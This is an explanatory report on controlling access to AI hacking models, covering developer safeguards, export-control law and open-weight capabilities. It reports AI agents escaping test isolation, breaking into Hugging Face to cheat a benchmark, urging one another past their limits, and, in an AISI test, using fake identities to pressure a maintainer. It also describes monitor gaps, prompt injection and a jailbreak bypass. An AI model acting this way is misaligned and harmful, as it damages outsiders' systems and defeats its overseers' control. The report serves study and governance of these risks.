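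Restricting outputs makes it harder for customers to decide which flaws matter, because they cannot ask for an exploit to test each flaw. VulnCheck's comparison suggests that Claude's severity ratings are often too high, so customers may spend time on flaws that pose little danger. Claude Security also needs source code, so a hospital cannot use it on a medical device if only the manufacturer has the code. The tool may also miss flaws that arise from how a network is set up.

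What incident responders need to ask depends on what they have just found, and a product that sorts alerts may have no function for working out what an unfamiliar piece of malware did. Researchers who want to measure the model's abilities, as AISI does, also need to use it directly.

A managed service can cover more security work than a constrained product, because staff at an approved testing firm could use the model to attack a client's live system with permission. The developer then has to trust those staff. A constrained product, which has no such staff between the model and the customer, can do only defensive work, and Anthropic requires it to keep records.

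Even with the prompt box removed, somebody could influence the model by hiding instructions in the code it scans, a method called *prompt injection*. Anthropic says that it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its intended task. Those measures would also have to work when nobody is trying to misuse the model.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to test how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model not intended for release, could build exploits. To measure their full ability, it reduced their refusals and switched off the classifiers that screen customers' requests. The tests also ran without the usual standing instructions and the second model that checks risky actions. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI,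 2026) says they did not run on these tests.

The test machines were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a supporting service. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of its servers, gained administrator control of at least one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

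The agents were trying to cheat. The benchmark had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The break-in did not improve their scores, because most agents already had the answer they needed to submit. They wrongly believed the scoring system would also check how they had got it.

Some agents declined to take part because they judged the activity unethical. Another noted in its reasoning that its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face, and paused. It continued after a different agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Training had given some agents limits, but in a large group, a few willing agents were enough to cause the harm.

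OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier, according to the timeline in the technical report from OpenAI.

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an unofficial message board, and forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July response |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity linked to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
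| 5 July | Signs that somebody had taken control of the supporting service | Rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public report of a break-in the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Investigated, stopped the tests and linked them to the break-in the next day |

Hugging Face detected and disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. OpenAI then shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It moved risky tests to more strongly isolated machines with two separate layers of network controls. It also began requiring monitors to read the models' reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

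### Mythos 5 and a real software project

AISI's incident happened later that month, during a comparison of two simulated networks. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times. It had asked for the developers' cyber classifiers to be off, as they usually are in its tests. It had also deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

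AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are rough because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The agent also tried to persuade other people to run harmful code, and one of them opened it in an isolated system built for suspicious files. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on someone being careful rather than on a technical barrier.

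On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July. The team found it through general security monitoring because AISI had no live monitoring of the tests.

Some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. These instructions only partly explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI's first account did not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Since the incident, AISI has required a reason for giving any test internet access, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended.

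According to Out-Law, some commentators suspected that the incidents were publicity stunts. This is hard to believe of the OpenAI case because, as Willison argues, Hugging Face would have had to take part. It is also hard to believe of AISI, which had no model to sell.

### What anyone running such a model should do

The first duty is to isolate the model from real systems and check the isolation before each test. Cutting the internet connection was not enough at OpenAI, because the agents could still reach a shared service that was connected. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators of its pre-release models to start by letting the model try to escape, ideally inside a second isolated system and under close supervision. It also asks them to confirm that every task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task are more likely to look for a way around the rules.

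The model should receive the scope in writing. Anthropic recommends instructions such as "You should not access the internet" over statements such as "You do not have internet access". If such a statement is false, it can mislead the model. In four earlier incidents, an evaluator told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when a mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic thinks the models may have interpreted signs of real systems as part of the simulation.

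A person or another model should check risky actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI's coding tool can pass any action that needs extra permissions to a second model, which may block it or ask the user. For a security firm, the actions to check would include contacting a new address, using a password the agent has found, and publishing code. A person should approve anything that affects an outsider, because the agent may be wrong about who owns a system.

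Live monitoring has to be able to stop the model as well as record what it does. For its own tests, Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff must then pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. That would have been fast enough to interrupt the Hugging Face break-in, which took days, but too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database, which could take seconds.

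Staff also need to know what to report and who can stop a test. At OpenAI, one team saw warning signs in May that another team needed in July. Reports should also reach affected outsiders. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models had broken into three organisations' systems, and that neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed. The earliest break-in happened in April, but Anthropic found the three in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. It later found a fourth.

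These duties apply to a developer's own staff at least as much as to its customers. Employees often use stronger models with fewer safeguards, and no access programme vets the tests they run. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. It also admits that its security work in the spring neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

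Approved customers have so far received more recommendations than requirements. OpenAI recommends that Daybreak users isolate the model, define its scope and monitor its actions, and strongly encourages them to have a second model review risky steps. Anthropic requires organisations that evaluate its pre-release models to follow its new practices, but at the end of August it was still preparing similar practices for partners using Mythos 5.

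### Is there evidence that these measures are enough?

OpenAI has published the most specific results. After the incident, it tested how often its models would attack systems outside their task during ExploitGym. The standing instructions and software that ChatGPT customers use could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. It also found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

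Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so their success at recognising the same behaviour is weaker evidence of how they would handle something new. If a company's 100,000 test runs had produced 1,000 attacks, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 10. The Hugging Face agents also shared their discoveries, so one agent's success could help many others.

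Anthropic searched its evaluation records for more incidents like the four it knew about. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. Anthropic reported that the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The search is good evidence that such cases were rare, though it depended on Claude recognising misconduct by other Claude models.

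Better training may make models less likely to break out and attack other systems. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating, and the model tried to do both in simulations. Several of the company's public models did not behave nearly as badly in the same simulations. But another AI model simulated the computer systems, and Mythos 5 had already attacked a real project in AISI's test.

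Human review has a mixed record. An attentive maintainer stopped the malicious code in AISI's case, but OpenAI's on-call staff let the June test continue after an alert. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. A customer that handles its own alerts could make the same mistake, particularly if most alerts concern permitted work. With a customer's consent, developers could measure this by secretly staging misuse in its account and counting how often its staff catch it.

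## What can governments require or forbid?

Developers chose almost all of these controls themselves and can relax them at will. A government can make controls compulsory. It can also cut off everyone's access to a model, as the United States did in June 2026 when it used export law to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days. Officials had earlier tried to apply the same law to hacking tools, and took more than eight years to produce a rule that security researchers could work with.

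### The first attempt to control hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on which weapons and *dual-use* goods (those with both civilian and military uses) should need an export licence. Each member then writes the agreed list into its own law. In December 2013 the group added entries on *intrusion software*, which is roughly software that gets past a computer's protections to take data or change how a program runs. The entries covered the systems that create, deliver and control intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself.

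In May 2015, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft export rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. The rule would have required a licence to send certain items, including penetration testing products and unpublished research on how to exploit computers, to any country except Canada. The bureau would normally have refused a licence for anything with zero-day exploit capabilities, and it could have asked applicants for source code.

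Under the draft, a researcher in Boston who found a flaw in a phone made in South Korea might have needed a licence to send the manufacturer a full explanation of how to exploit it. The office received almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters complained that the definitions were too broad and technically wrong, that honest companies would need too many licences, and that the control on technical knowledge could cripple research. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the office that its attempts to clarify the draft had not made it narrower or less vague.

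Privacy International, a campaign group, disagreed, arguing in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the controls did not restrict research into exploits, or even their sale. That is a fair reading of the software entries, which do not cover the exploit itself. But the office had listed proprietary research on exploitation as controlled technology, and researchers who could face prosecution had good reason to follow the strictest plausible reading.

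In 2016 the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, told the industry that the United States would not implement the 2013 Wassenaar entries, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*. American negotiators instead went back to the Wassenaar group, and by December 2017 they had narrowed the software entry to tools for "command and control" and exempted basic update tools. They also won an exemption for technical knowledge that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, counted this exemption as a success for the United States. The security researcher Katie Moussouris told CyberScoop that people doing such work would no longer have to worry about needing a licence.

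The American rule of October 2021 put these changes into effect, with a broad exception that lets exporters send the controlled tools to most countries without applying for a license. The exception does not cover countries under the strictest embargoes, such as Iran, or most government buyers in a longer list of countries. It also excludes most private buyers in China and Russia, unless the purpose is disclosing software flaws or responding to incidents. Exporters cannot use it if they have reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission. The rule took effect in March 2022 after a delay (Mohawk Global, *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March*, 2022), and the Commerce Department issued the final version that May.

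The exception depends on who the buyer is and what they plan to do, which Anthropic and OpenAI also ask applicants. But the rules do not cover published software, so anyone anywhere can still download Metasploit. They would probably not cover a model with public weights either. Export law therefore mainly affects developers who already control who gets their product.

### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking ability. A developer could ask whether an unfinished model qualified as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA would decide with the help of secret tests. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing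 the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order ruled out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

A draft that the White House rejected in May would have given the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray noted in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that this was the administration's first direct involvement in testing leading models before release.

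Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group on 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved the release. Sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear this would be the order's first test case. But the agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, so officials could not yet rely on it to decide what should happen if somebody found a problem after release.

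Within three days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it. Officials called Anthropic on Friday 12 June. A senior official told Fox Business that the company showed "recklessness" in its response. A source close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details and only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that it never refused to fix anything. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports both accounts.

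At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national in any country could use either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

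Customers had a similar problem, because a company might have connected Fable to its sales software or coding tools, and foreign employees could then have used the model without choosing to or knowing it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to trace every such connection and identify which employees could reach the models through it. A rule based on nationality is therefore hard to follow, even for a company that knows who its employees are.

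On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as writing that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back first. Fable, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline for everyone for four more days. This suggests that officials trusted the vetting of users more than the safeguards.

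OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day, at first only to a small group of partners. It limited the release at the government's request, not under a licence order. OpenAI had shared the partners' names with the government, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes them as government-approved. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". A request like this is easier to make than a legal order and harder to challenge, because the company has formally agreed to it. This one came two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's product.

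Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments or if circumstances changed.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also notify officials of serious ways around the safeguards, show them its reports on attackers before publication, and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. It promised staff and computing power for joint research and will work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. The law firm Spencer Fane called the outcome a ceasefire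 in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Lutnick wrote that the models could reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the administration was worried about Chinese access to Mythos and alarmed by a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* notes that the reported Chinese connection rests on anonymous sources. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said the bypass gave Fable the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities through Fable.

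Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described something much smaller, a method that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic added that Fable had identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and all of them succeeded.

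Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with governments. The test does not show whether the same trick could have unlocked more than Amazon tried. But Anthropic named the models it had used, and it reported that government testers who examined both the old and the new safeguards considered them extraordinarily strong. The officials who described a cyber weapon offered nothing as specific. On the public evidence, the bypass probably gave attackers little they could not already get from other models.

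Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so users face more refusals. Attackers can still use one of the other eight models.

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised a protest letter that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June. The signatories included Katie Moussouris, who had welcomed the Wassenaar exemptions years earlier. *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (Stamos, Aboukhadijeh and colleagues, 2026) argued that any model must recognise insecure code to write secure code, so officials should not treat this ability as offensive. It also warned that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

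The signatories argued both that other models could do the same work and that defenders had lost their best tools. If GPT-5.5 was just as good at the task in Amazon's report, defenders could switch to it, and the shutdown would mainly hurt them in harder work, where Fable and Mythos had an advantage. Stamos similarly said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable could show that a flaw was exploitable, but only the restricted Mythos models could build complete attacks from such demonstrations without human help. The strongest complaint is therefore that approved users lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks because of a problem in Fable.

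Not all the signatories wanted AI regulation, but they agreed that any regulation should include scientific tests, a democratic process for making the rules, fair enforcement with time to fix problems, and no more restriction than public safety requires.

Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, have also started drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The proposal scores each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's method would score high on ease of use, since it needed only a simple request, but low on added ability if Anthropic's tests are right. If the scale adds the scores, a harmless jailbreak that anyone can use could look moderately serious. The scale would work better if a jailbreak that adds no ability could never get a high total.

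### Is answering a prompt an export?

Export law covers knowledge as well as goods. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country is a *deemed export* to that person's home country. For example, an employer that lets an Indian engineer in California read a controlled chip design is treated as having exported it to India. The rule does not count permanent residents of the United States as foreigners.

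The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it a private letter, without public consultation. Just Security notes that the department has used these "is informed" letters fairly often to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The department had never used one to restrict access to an AI model.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), law professor Rozenshtein considers three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its answers, and use of the running model. The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But users of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect the developer's own foreign staff. Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they help somebody build attack tools. Use of the running model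 is the hardest to fit into the law.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the problem with that third option. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access alone is not a release. Fable's users send a question and receive an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. The government could reply that distillation lets somebody copy a model's skill from its answers. But engineers can also reconstruct something like the source code of an ordinary program, and American law does not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

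The department's position is also awkward because it issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is generally not an export. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that one of the two legal powers Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used it to restrict foreigners everywhere, including in allied countries. The other power allows temporary controls on emerging technology, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before.

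An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so a ruling was probably no longer urgent. Members of the House of Representatives had also questioned this new use of the law in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

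Congress could settle the question of remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' use of listed technology over the internet. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes it as an attempt to close a perceived "cloud loophole". The House's vote suggests that existing law does not give the department this power.

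The Act would not set a threshold for which models are dangerous enough to control. Without one, the department could repeat the June order with better legal backing and still leave developers unsure which models it might restrict. Mayer Brown suggests the department could instead publish the technical characteristics that concern it and apply them to every developer. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

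Even a clear law would be hard to enforce abroad. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls need physical chokepoints, such as chips with serial numbers that inspectors can count. A hosted model does have a chokepoint, because the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did within hours. But the developer cannot easily tell foreigners from Americans on the same company account, and if somebody copies the weights, the developer cannot switch off the copy.

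### The government as user and gatekeeper

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect American government networks and infrastructure. It got full access to Claude Mythos Preview in about the second week of June, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Anthropic's first private partners had gotten access two months earlier. CISA also lacked clear guidance from the White House on the model.

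Trump's order had given the Department of Homeland Security, working through CISA, 30 days to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. CISA was given this job about a week before it had full access to Mythos Preview itself, so it had little experience to share with a small hospital about which tool to use or how many staff it would need.

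The NSA has much more influence under the order. Its director decides which models the framework covers, and the agency helps design the tests and the rules for early access. The NSA protects sensitive government systems and breaks into foreign ones. These two roles give it expertise that few other agencies have, but they also create a conflict of interest.

During the 30 days of early access, the NSA could use a new model to search for zero-days before most defenders could use it to find and fix them. Most of Anthropic's private partners found hundreds of flaws each in their first six weeks with Mythos Preview, so a month is long enough to build a useful stock of zero-days. The government's equities process should apply to any new flaws the NSA finds, but it allows the board to keep some secret. The NSA might also prefer a long testing period or a short list of partners, since either would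 leave more flaws unpatched.

There is no public evidence that the NSA has misused early access in this way. The order allows rules on how the government may use a model during the 30 days, and the final framework could use them to limit this conflict. The rules could let the agency test the model only on software that its evaluators prepare for the purpose, and require them to report any real flaw they find to the software's maker. A defensive agency such as CISA could share the decision on which models to cover, instead of only advising the NSA's director.

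There is good reason to keep some test tasks secret, because developers could train their models on the answers if every task were published. But a developer that doesn't know the threshold has trouble planning a release or arguing that the government has treated it unfairly. The NSA could publish the kinds of ability it measures and the score that brings a model under the framework, while keeping the tasks secret.

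The government is also a customer, and it has been in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration put the company on a national security blacklist. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised the Pentagon's earlier decision to drop Anthropic. The same administration was choosing suppliers, fighting one of them in court and deciding whether that supplier could sell its best product. It also helps review applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier, which gives it some say over who the company's customers are. None of this proves that the order was a punishment, and officials gave a security reason for it.

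### Licences, tests, security rules and liability

| Instrument | When it takes effect | What it handles best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Before a foreign user gets access | Transfers of weights to known buyers | Published weights, domestic attackers |
| Compulsory testing | Before release | Dangerous abilities, weak safeguards | Accidents inside the developer, bypasses found later |
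| Security standard for weights | As soon as the model exists | Theft | Misuse by approved users |
| Liability | After harm | Careless vetting and monitoring | Attacks that nobody can trace to a model |

An export licence works best when the government knows what is leaving the country and who will receive it. If a developer wanted to install an exploit-finding model in a foreign data centre, officials could check the centre's owner, building and security before the weights left the country. They could not check each of the millions of people sending questions to a hosted model.

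Anthropic supports compulsory testing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors find unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. Anthropic already does many such tests, so a legal requirement would cost it less than it would cost a small competitor. But a developer might also want a testing law for the protection it could offer. In the June case, a proper law could have let Anthropic see the evidence against Fable, given it a set time to fix the problem, and allowed it to appeal.

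Such a law would also have to cover what happens after release. Anthropic, government testers and outside companies spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, but Amazon's researchers still found a way around some of them within days. The law would also have to cover models that nobody plans to release, such as the research model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in, because a test required before sale would not prevent accidents of that kind.

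American states have passed laws on frontier AI models before Congress has. California's 2025 law requires large developers to report serious safety incidents and publish how they protect unreleased weights, but it does not make them wait for approval. Pillsbury (2026) reports that New York has passed laws on such models too, and that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws. Developers would have fewer sets of rules to follow, but replacing state duties with a voluntary federal framework would leave the public less protected.

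A security standard is the most direct way to address theft, because it applies whether or not a model has customers. A government could require an outside audit against RAND's security levels and publish the result. It would probably also have to help developers reach the highest level.

Liability gives developers a financial reason to vet and monitor users properly, without officials having to write detailed rules. It works only if victims can connect an attack to a model, which they will rarely be able to do if the attacker used a stolen copy. Damages can also exceed what a company could pay, and most AI startups would go bankrupt if they had to cover an attack as costly as NotPetya.

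Liability can also discourage useful access, because developers would pay for harm their customers cause but not for attacks that a refused customer could have prevented. Suppose giving a water company access would earn the developer $50,000 in profit, prevent $2 million of expected damage to the public, and add $100,000 of expected damage from misuse. Access would leave the public far better off, but a developer that had to pay for all the misuse would expect to lose $50,000 and would probably refuse. A law could reduce this problem by holding developers liable only if they failed to follow an approved standard for vetting and monitoring.

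Criminal law targets the attackers themselves. Trump's order also tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecuting attackers adds no new burden for defenders, but it has little effect on hackers who work for a hostile state or live in a country that will not extradite them.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.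 It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

The Act does not require the Commission's approval before each release or specify which defenders should get a restricted model. The amount of computing used in training is a crude guide to hacking ability. OpenAI used further training to make GPT-5.6-Cyber far more likely to comply with requests for attack tools, and such training can take much less computing than building the original model. The developer's duty to assess risks therefore matters more for these models than the computing threshold.

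Britain has relied more on cooperation. The government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 without giving it legal power to demand a model or delay a release, so its tests have depended on agreements with developers. But the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to supply a program believing that somebody is likely to use it for hacking. That offence fits selling a tool to a suspicious buyer better than it fits hosting a model for millions of users, a few of whom will almost certainly misuse it.

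The European Union and Britain can set conditions for selling a model in their markets, but this does not guarantee that their hospitals and power companies can get one. Lutnick's June order cut off European users of Fable and Mythos along with everyone else. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the EU needed to secure its own AI supply. Until it does, a European defender that depends on an American model needs a backup that the US government cannot cut off, such as an open-weight model on its own machines.

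## How long can restriction last, and should the weights be published?

A restricted model gives defenders a head start, which ends when attackers can get an equally good model without being vetted. That model will most likely be open-weight, since anyone can download it. A rival's hosted model matters less if the rival also controls who uses it and how. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Claude Mythos Preview and was also a large jump in hacking ability, but OpenAI kept safeguards on it.

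### How long is the lead?

In June 2026 Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Other groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on security tasks.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open model with a closed one that performs about as well, then counts the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the network result less because it has few such simulations. AISI's internal tests showed a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

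*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimates that GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the leading models. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the later GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026, was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's security index. So the lead has recently been about half a year. Whether the lead is still shrinking is hard to tell, because AISI and Epoch AI use different tests.

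Anthropic's researchers think the head start from Mythos Preview is already over. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that comparable models had arrived, because GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself. Z.ai had planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

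Barry's estimate suggests a longer lead, because six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview was out. Both accounts could be right if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview but succeeds less often. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model. But attackers only need a model that is good enough for their targets, and for some targets such a model took less than five months to appear.

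### What can open-weight models already do?

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together, and the results below come from UK AISI / CAISI (2026). ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into exploits. The network attack test uses AISI's 32-step corporate range.

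| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks that ended with the model running its own code on the target | Not listed | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | Not listed | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 could therefore sometimes break into a small, badly defended network once given a way in, but it could not finish the hardest kind of exploit. One success in ten attempts is a very rough measure, because the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

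Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max-Preview a few days after Kimi K3. The policy group Aspen Digital describes the Qwen model as second only to Claude Fable 5, but Alibaba published no benchmarks to support that. Its 2.4 trillion parameters (another word for weights) are a weak indicator of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 has only 320 billion, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, and CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work in September. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

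The most concrete demonstration involved Firefox. Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw before users are protected. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each Firefox version came out. The model worked out the flaw from the fix and built a web page that copied a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. This worked on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

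Firefox has other protections, so the fix alone was not enough. On the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 got past them with a second, previously unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. The six successes were therefore not independent. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox project as a whole, much more than the individual attacks cost. They spent a similar amount on Chrome and failed to break it.

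### What happened to AI security tools that people published?

In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. DARPA planted flaws in real open-source programs. The seven finalists' systems found 54 of these and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted and produced patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

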